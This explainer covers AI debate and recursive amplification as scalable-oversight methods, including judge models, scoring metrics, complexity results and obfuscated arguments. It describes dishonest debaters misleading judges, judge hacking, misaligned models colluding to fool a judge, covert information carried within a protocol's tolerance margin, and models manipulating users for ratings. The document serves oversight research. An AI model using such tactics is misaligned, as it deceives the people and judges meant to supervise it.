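# Judge and checker models for AI debate and recursive deliberation

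## What judges and checkers do in debate and recursive deliberation

Debate and recursive deliberation are two ways of supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor could not answer alone. In a debate, AI models argue about an answer before a judge, either a person or another model, who decides whether to accept the answer. In recursive deliberation, a person or a model splits a hard question into easier ones, has models answer those, and combines the results into a full answer. AI safety researchers published proposals for both in 2018 as forms of scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system can do more than its supervisors.

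Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, so somebody or something has to recognise which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard this is. For some tasks, a person can show the model what to do. For others, the person can't do the task but can recognise a good result, as with a robot's backflip. For the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It also warns against the usual workaround of rewarding a measurable proxy. For example, a model that maximises user-reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

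Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of the passport, but can weigh each point once a debater has raised it. The debate follows a single line of argument because, in theory, strong opponents will steer it to the point that decides the answer. In an idealised version, this lets a judge settle questions that would take far more computing power than it has to answer alone.

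Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. In their own small test, an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two competing programs chose them.

### A debate on a maths problem

Language models can now play the full debate game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to argue both sides of maths problems before a weaker model, and published some of the debates. In one problem, paraphrased here, y is three quarters of x, and x^y = y^x. The sum x + y is a fraction r/s in lowest terms, and the task is to find r + s.

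The proposer, the debater that offers an answer, took logarithms of the second equation, substituted ¾x for y and found x = (4/3)⁴ = 256/81. This gives y = 64/27 and a sum of 448/81, so the answer is 529. The critic, the debater that evaluates or attacks the answer, named no error but asked the judge to scrutinize a passage that used the derivative of (ln t)/t to show that two different numbers could satisfy the equation. In a rebuttal, the proposer called the derivative standard and correct, and the critique baseless. The judge ruled for the proposer in four sentences, confirming the values of x and y, the lowest terms and the final sum.

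| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The question, then the critique | The critic's hidden reasoning, the known answer |
| Critic | The question and the written solution | The proposer's hidden reasoning, the known answer |
| Judge | The question and the transcript | Either debater's hidden reasoning, the known answer |

The judge reads the debate transcript but not the long private reasoning that both debaters do before each turn. In this debate, the researchers deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge had to decide only whether the proposer's original final answer was correct, regardless of what it thought of the argument or the critic's conduct.

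The critic's vagueness fits one of the two critic prompts that Kenton and colleagues used. Under that prompt, a critic that cannot find a mistake should not concede, since it may have missed one, and should point the judge to the part most worth checking. A critic that has found a mistake is more useful. In another published debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and based its answer on a boundary value of about 3.62 for their sum. The critic replied that at this value the proposer's cubic equation has only one real root, so no three such numbers exist. The judge checked the algebra, found the critic was right and rejected the answer.

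### The same problem by amplification

Amplification assumes that a person who cannot answer a question may still know how to break it into smaller questions. For the problem above, the person might first ask which x satisfies x^y = y^x when y is ¾x, and get back 256/81. A second question yields y = 64/27, and a third yields x + y = 448/81 in lowest terms. The person then adds 448 and 81 and reports 529.

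In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a question into subquestions, independent copies of one model answer them, and the person combines the results. The same model then learns to give the person's final answer directly. At first its answers are random and don't help, so it learns the simple answers that the person can reach unaided. Once the model can give those answers, the person can use them to work through slightly harder questions, and the model learns those in turn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the results. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the central step to a human answering a question with access to a model, and notes that the human need not be there every time.

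The 2018 experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of a person. The system learned from tens of thousands of examples how to split these tasks, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world problems.

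Debate grew out of this work. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving describes it as a variant of Christiano's question-splitting. The main difference is that debate includes a critic who gains by exposing wrong subanswers. Nobody in basic amplification has that incentive, so if the copy that computed y had returned 64/81, the person combining the results would have had to notice the error. However, the critic also gains by persuading the judge of an error that does not exist. Irving and colleagues thought the two schemes could borrow from each other, for instance by training the model that picks subquestions to catch the answering model in inconsistencies.

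The judge settles the main question in debate, and whoever combines the subanswers settles it in amplification. Irving and colleagues called this second role the Checker and likened it to the debate judge. The name is confusing because "checker" more naturally describes a smaller job, which is to test one claim, step or answer and pass the result to the judge or the training process. A calculator that confirms 448 and 81 share no factor is a checker in this sense. So is the tool that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave debaters and judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which confirmed that a quoted passage appeared in the source article. In amplification, a checker would test a subanswer before it reaches the person who relies on it. A critic differs from a checker because its reward depends on the verdict. Recursive debate brings judging and checking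 close together, because the debaters move from a claim to one of its disputed subclaims, and then to a smaller one, until what is left is simple enough for the judge to check.

### Who chooses the side, and debates without a judge

Debate experiments differ in who decides what each debater defends. In assigned debate, the experimenter gives the two debaters opposing answers. In open debate, as studied by Kenton and colleagues (2024), one debater defends the answer it would have chosen anyway, and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further and lets the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer.

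Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. Consultancy also has an assigned form, where the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, and an open form, where it defends the answer it chooses. In assigned consultancy, the judge will do badly because in half of all cases it hears only an argument for the wrong answer, and this makes debate look good by comparison. Kenton and colleagues made the same point about their own assigned baseline. Open consultancy is the fairer test and is closer to how a developer would use a single model.

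Sam Bowman, who works on scalable oversight at New York University and Anthropic, defended assigning sides to debaters in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A listener had asked why debate should not work more like peer review, where authors believe what they submit. Bowman replied that nobody should assume a model will pick the side its evidence best supports. Its motives may be alien, he argued, which makes the situation more like a criminal trial.

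A separate line of research uses the word "debate" for a method without a judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting immediately, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With one model, the immediate vote averaged 76.9% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best version with discussion and 72.1% for a single copy. The order was the same with a second model. The paper also proves that, in an idealised model of the discussion, talking leaves each participant's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. These results count against group discussion as a way to improve answers, but they bear much less on debate before a judge, where one party earns a reward for finding faults and another party decides.

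### Two uses for a verdict

A verdict can serve as a reward during training or as a decision about one particular answer. Training a model with rewards from a model judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, minus any penalty for bad formatting or excess length. When the correct answer is known, an automatic comparison can replace the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

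In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the pressure of debate makes that first answer correct. Lies matter more to someone using a debate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, because a winning lie would lead them to reject a good answer or accept a bad one. Debate at deployment also carries the risk that two already misaligned models collude to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton would train models for debate first and only then run occasional full debates to catch bad behaviour.

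Judge errors also affect the two uses differently. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over many problems, but consistent errors do not, and training will push a model towards exploiting them. This is how judge hacking begins, with the model winning approval through the judge's mistakes instead of through correct answers. In a single decision, a random error does as much damage as a consistent one.

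### Why the judge is often a model

The 2018 debate proposal had a human judge, but Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short. They suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They assumed that judging is easier than debating, so the model would not need to be as capable as the debaters. Researchers could measure its reliability by comparing its verdict with a human's on the same debate.

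The practical case for using models as judges has since grown stronger. Elasky and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive and usually come from a separate collection effort, which delays training and means the labels describe an older version of the model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no person can judge quickly. Automatic tests can't replace human judges where quality is partly a matter of judgement, since code, for example, can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

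Replacing a human judge with a model removes the original reason for trusting the verdict. In the scheme that Bowman described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, every answer that people rely on traces back to a human who fully understood why it was correct, and a judge without a satisfying argument could stay at 50–50. When a model judges, people instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. It is hard to say how much this weakens oversight. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters share similar designs and training data, so their experiments may miss failures that would appear between a person and a far more capable machine. But human judges are also fallible. Bowman raised the possibility that they have blind spots that no amount of training removes, and thought the evidence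 too thin to say how much to worry.

### Scoring the judge

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more harmful in training because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers.

Plain accuracy can hide the difference between a judge that accepts every answer and one that tries to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, the first judge is 70% accurate. The second can have the same accuracy if it accepts some incorrect answers and rejects some correct ones.

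| | Accepts everything | Tries to discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (true positives, TP) | 70 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives, FN) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN) | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0.36 |

Both judges are 70% accurate, but the first judge's verdicts are uninformative because it accepts every answer. Macro-F1 shows the difference by scoring a judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores. The score for right answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which for the first judge is 140/170, or 0.82. The score for wrong answers uses TN in place of TP, and is zero for this judge because it never rejects an answer. The average is 0.41. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share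 of correct answers varied between their settings and because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer.

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, puts all four counts into one formula:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and is 0 when the verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth. For a judge that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which analysts usually record as 0. Kenton and colleagues used MCC to follow a judge through training, where accuracy would have been especially misleading. Their proposer reached about 75% correct answers at its best under debate, so a judge that accepted every answer would still have been about 75% accurate at that point.

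Calculating either measure requires knowing the true answers, which is why so much of this research uses maths, code and logic puzzles. In these experiments, both measures also depend only on the final answer. If a proposer reached 529 through faulty algebra, its answer would count as correct, and a judge's decision to reject it because of the algebra would count as a false negative.

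## Deciding a long argument by checking a small part of it

A judge who cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to settle it by checking one small piece, if the debaters lead the judge to the right piece. At each step of a recursive debate, the proposer splits the disputed claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the critic picks one to dispute next.

Suppose the debaters split each claim into three subclaims and the debate goes down ten levels. The full tree of claims would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, end points, and the judge checks one of them. The debaters write out only 30 subclaims in all, because each round splits just one disputed claim.

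Checking one end point can be enough because, if the main claim is false and the split is valid, at least one of the three subclaims is also false. The critic picks a false one, and the same reasoning applies at each level until the judge reaches a false end point. If the main claim is true and the proposer splits it honestly, every end point is true and the critic has no false claim to pick. The judge also has to be satisfied that each of the ten splits is valid, since a proposer could otherwise support a false claim with three true but irrelevant subclaims.

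How often a debate reaches the error depends heavily on whether the critic knows where it is. If only one of the 59,049 end points is false, a critic that picks at random will reach it on average once in 59,049 debates. A critic that picks correctly 90% of the time at each of the ten levels will reach it in only about 35% of debates (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Irving and colleagues illustrated the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose a proposer claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. At each step, it must give the number of primes in each half of the disputed range.

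| Disputed range | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 |

The judge checks the additions and then a single number. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the proposer loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

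The method works only if debaters have to stand by what they have said. In Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit test, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit at the start. Likewise, if a critic claims that a certain lemma contains the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long, it must not be allowed to switch to an earlier line when the proposer defends the lemma. The debate may end at a step full of terms that the judge has never seen, where the judge can check only the logic. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and left open whether people can judge such steps reliably.

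### Amplification has to cover every branch

Amplification has no critic to choose a branch, so it has to cover all of them. Working through the same tree in full would require answering 59,049 end questions and combining answers at 29,524 points above them. Christiano and colleagues' trained model predicts the combined answers, which reduces the work to one split and three predictions per question, but a wrong prediction can affect every answer that builds on it.

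Debate also requires less of the person than amplification does, as a reader named Rohin points out in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might work. In amplification the person must be able to find a good way to split the question, while in debate a debater can find it and the person only has to verify it. This helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose from. In the holiday example, a critic can defeat a bad choice of destination by naming a better one, whereas amplification would have to compare destinations in pairs, level after level.

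### What optimal debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can settle only what it can compute. If one debater supplies an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, a class called NP. With a reply from a critic, the proposer wins if it has a statement x that the judge accepts whatever the critic's reply y:

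∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge. Each additional turn adds a "there is" or "for every" to the formula and may make harder problems solvable.

When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the calculation takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. Working out which player wins a game of Go with a limit on turns is also in PSPACE. The 2018 theorem is that for any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

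The theorem has demanding premises:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power and always find their best move.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure and never makes a mistake.
- The question has a definite yes-or-no answer, which that procedure can settle.
- The number of turns and the length of each statement grow only polynomially.
- Any randomness in the process under debate is fixed in advance. Otherwise, a proposer simulating the weather, say, could choose random variations that look plausible at each step but lead to a wildly improbable result.

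Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. People make systematic errors, so a human judge would not meet the theorem's premises. Training may also fail to find optimal play. For example, both debaters might become honest and lose the ability to expose lies, and a debater that started lying again could then win.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

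A debate protocol that assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power can rely on it to search through every possible argument, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes that assumption. If a model needs T steps to solve a problem without having to convince anyone, the honest debater's work in the paper's basic protocols grows in proportion to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a million steps, log T is about 20. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

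The simplest protocol applies the halving method to a calculation. The proposer gives the state of the calculation at its midpoint, and the critic says which half contains the error. Twenty rounds narrow a million-step calculation to a single step, which the judge checks. In a quicker protocol, the proposer writes out every step and the critic names one that is wrong. This is a form of cross-examination, in which the judge can consult selected parts of the record and question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

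Some steps may depend on human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, and people will disagree. The protocol treats each judgement as random, with a certain probability of a "yes". Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long calculation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the calculation to be stable, meaning that if no probability shifts by more than a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. Taking the average of many yes-or-no answers is stable, but checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd is not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

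In one example, a proposer reviews the research on caffeine and learning. The proposer estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study, and the critic objects. Human raters then examine that study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgements is constant, but it can be large. With K equal to 1, the protocol's formula requires the judge to collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The constants seem chosen to keep the proof simple, and better ones may exist, but the theorem doesn't show that a realistic number of human judgements would be enough. It also covers only arguments that a person could, in principle, verify by going through every step.

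The tolerance for disagreement also gives the proposer some freedom. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied the same protocol, in which the judge rejects a reported probability only if it is off by more than a set margin. A proposer can therefore shift its reports within that margin and still win. These shifts can carry information about a question outside the debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater in an ordinary debate could do something similar by making only true points but selecting and ordering them to leave a particular impression. Holland and colleagues propose testing for deviations that persist over several rounds, which means more work for the judge. They measured the information in the transcript, and a real judge might not notice it or be influenced by it.

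### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits of the input and transcript combined that the judge can read and still reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The transcript can be any length.

By the main theorem, a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE with a polynomial-length set of notes that depends on the input's length but not on its content. Roughly, if debate can settle a problem efficiently at all, it can do so with a judge who reads very little.

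The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own procedure, which can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the value at every gate, and the critic gives the address of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of m gates, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads ℓ bits per debate can draw on at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates.

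Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is the minimum, though. If the judge's original procedure had n³ gates, the same formula would give about 63 bits, which is still very few.

The assumptions matter more than the exact figure. The debaters again have unlimited computing power. Both also know the judge's circuit, but nobody can write out a language model's judgement as a short list of simple rules for debaters to argue over. The paper lists opaque judges, debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models as open problems.

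### When the critic can only sample

A critic may not know which subclaim is false, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can locate the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the critic can pick subclaims at random. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then either chooses a subclaim to pursue or shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses.

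Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the proposer has miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic that picks one at random from the supposed two thirds has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. The protocol rules out narrow splits, such as 50 out of 99 papers supporting the claim, because a single error could overturn the result and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

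Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. The critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a lie down each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following it down d levels. In that example, with three levels of 99 papers each, 300 debates would expose a lie with a probability of about 99%, whereas the full tree has 970,299 end points.

Some arguments don't allow such savings. When each claim needs all three of its subclaims to hold, ρ is 3, and random sampling over ten levels would take on the order of 59,049 debates, as many as there are end points. The method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than for long proofs in which every step is necessary.

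Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, because finding a flaw reliably then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. Using substantially fewer queries would require assumptions about how people's judgements relate to one another.

### Does every bad argument have a rebuttal?

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to justify debate without assuming that people can understand hard questions by splitting them up. It starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong that if an option is terrible by a person's own values, it is possible to explain why to that person. The essay calls such an explanation a defeater. A model trained only to produce defeaters could learn to argue convincingly against anything, so the essay adds a second assumption, that bad defeaters have defeaters too. If an objection is misleading, someone can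 explain what is wrong with it, and the same is true of a misleading reply to that explanation. The argument for this second assumption is that it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if no explanation could show its fault.

The essay proposes judging each statement as it is made. A debater gains one point for seeming to refute the previous statement and loses two if the next statement seems to refute its own. A debater who concedes neither gains nor loses any further points. Under this scoring, a debater whose only remaining reply is misleading should concede if it expects its opponent to expose the reply.

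But good arguments may also have convincing rebuttals. If one more reply can always fool the judge, whoever speaks last wins. Rohin argued that debate must also assume that convincing dishonest replies eventually run out. The essay's author preferred a weaker assumption, that such replies are harder to find during training. But the author agreed that the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play if a dishonest debater can argue forever, and also gave up most of the case for the unusual scoring.

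There may also be a rebuttal that neither debater can find, or that takes too many steps to explain. The author considered it implausible that one reply could always expose a flaw in a large tree of reasoning. The judge also has to respond to good explanations. The author imagined someone who approves any travel route that an AI describes as "democratic" without checking its length. The premise helps only if that person will reconsider once a critic explains the mistake.

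The essay roughly estimates that a debater benefits from exposing a lie only if the refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. This must hold even for the lie that is easiest to defend, because a debater can choose that lie. The premise is reasonable as a claim about which explanations exist, but debate also needs trained models to find those explanations in time and judges to accept them. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

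### Questioning a single model

Someone using a chatbot usually has no critic to help judge its claims. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can still decide whether to accept the model's claim. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a limited verifier by answering its questions. Here the model is the prover, and the person judging its claim is the verifier. The person relies on checks of the claim itself and doesn't need to know how the model produced it.

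The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If the requirement is that Lee's sessions don't overlap, but Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joining a panel at 10:15, the check fails whatever the model says, and the organiser rejects the schedule. A pass is weak evidence, because checking one of 100 requirements at random would miss a single conflict 99% of the time.

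The approach works under these conditions:

- The claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout. A revised answer needs a new review.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- When the claim is true, the model is likely to supply what the person needs for the check.
- The person has a known minimum chance of doing each check correctly, even if the model presents its answer in a confusing way.
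- The person has the time and attention for enough checks.

In the schedule example, the organiser must therefore be able to draw up a complete list, choose from it at random and compare the model's answers with records that the model cannot alter. The organiser can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check.

Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this bound after every pass. Accepting only once the score reaches 20 keeps the probability of ever accepting a false claim to 5% or less, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the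 probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

These guarantees can require many checks. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then 0.9 to the power of 332, which is almost zero. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

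Random checks are more useful when each one tests the whole claim. For example, a person can check a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with a quick randomised calculation that exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with multiplying the matrices in full. The five tests kept false acceptances below 3.3%, within the 5% target, while full multiplication allowed up to 6.2% because the person might make a mistake. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and full multiplication also meets the target if the task is somewhat easier than assumed.

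Zhang and colleagues simulated the scheme by having a second model question the first and decide whether to accept its answer. They have not tested it on people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 101 of 151 correct initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67%) and 7 of 47 wrong ones (15%). On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 24 of 96 correct answers (25%) and 134 of 417 wrong ones (32%), so acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was correct. The guarantees did not apply to either test, because Haiku chose its own questions and had no checks with known error rates.

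### When a few checks make the judge worse

A judge can do worse with a few unreliable checks than with none. In one informal experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, debated 106 questions about invented worlds, with one copy assigned the wrong answer. The debaters had a page-long description of each world, but the judge did not. After reading the debate, the judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions to a checker, another copy of the model that had the description.

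| Questions allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for the 20-question test, which comes from only 39. In about 60% of the debates that the larger judge got right without questions but wrong with them, the checker gave misleading answers about the honest debater's claims. In one case, the judge asked whether the description said that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the checker simply answered "no". In about 80% of such debates with the smaller judge, the judge instead asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the checker's "yes" as support for the wrong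 answer.

In the experiment, the checker is fallible, the judge chooses what to ask it, and the debaters cannot respond to the results. In the recursive protocols, the critic chooses the disputed point, and the check on that point decides the debate. A more careful checker might remove much of the larger judge's problem. It would help the smaller judge less, because that judge made most of its errors after receiving correct answers.

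## Arguments whose error cannot be located

Recursive debate needs a critic that can tell which subclaim is false. When researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics problems in 2019 and 2020, honest debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

### The human debate experiments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of the experiments. Two debaters who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who did not, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters were members of the research team and hired contractors, and the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of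 the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

At first the debaters exchanged short messages freely, and workers hired online judged the result. These workers tended to rush, but even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano published *Debate update*, the team was screening its judges. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

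Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The team changed the rules as it found each tactic.

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| A debater evades questions | Both debaters list claims and objections, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | The debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
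| A debater changes what a phrase means | Cross-examination |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim costs points |
| A debater claims 99.99% confidence where 98% is right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

Cross-examination was developed in response to debates like one about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The water displaced by the ice alone does increase, but the water displaced by the ice and air together does not. The debater used "its displacement" in the first sense to defend the increase and in the second to defend the spill. Explaining this took more words than the format allowed, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

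In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy does not know which half of the argument is under attack. If its answers give the claim one consistent meaning, the opponent attacks the half that fails under that meaning. If its answers conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up little of the judge's time.

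Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes. In one, the debaters rewound the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner. In another, the questions went to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The problem the team could not fix arises because real debaters' computing power is limited.

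### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes ran into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But the honest side could not point to a flaw in the argument, and under the rules an argument counted as correct unless a flaw was exposed.

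Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, and a few faulty steps are enough to make it wrong. However, neither knows where those steps are, and the argument is too long to find them by random search.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which, so each step looks 99% likely to be true. An honest opponent who has to pick a step has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. A judge who checks steps at random would have to check 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

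A judge who looks at one step at a time and finds each of the 100 steps 99% likely cannot tell how far to trust the conclusion. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 100 hold would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the obfuscated argument, the chance is zero. If all the steps depended on one shared assumption and were otherwise certain, the chance would be 99%.

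The judge also cannot side with whoever objects, because a dishonest opponent of a sound argument can also claim there must be an error somewhere. Honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. To decide correctly for the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

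Obfuscated arguments are easy to make. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then defend each claim the same way, using another uncertain statement. After seven rounds, the argument rests on 128 claims. Exactly one is false, but each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

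Factoring is a more concrete example. The product of two different large primes has exactly one prime factor below its square root. A debater who claims the number is prime can split the range below the square root into intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know one of these claims is false. But a critic that could pick the false claim at every level of splitting would have factored the number, which is much harder than testing whether it is prime.

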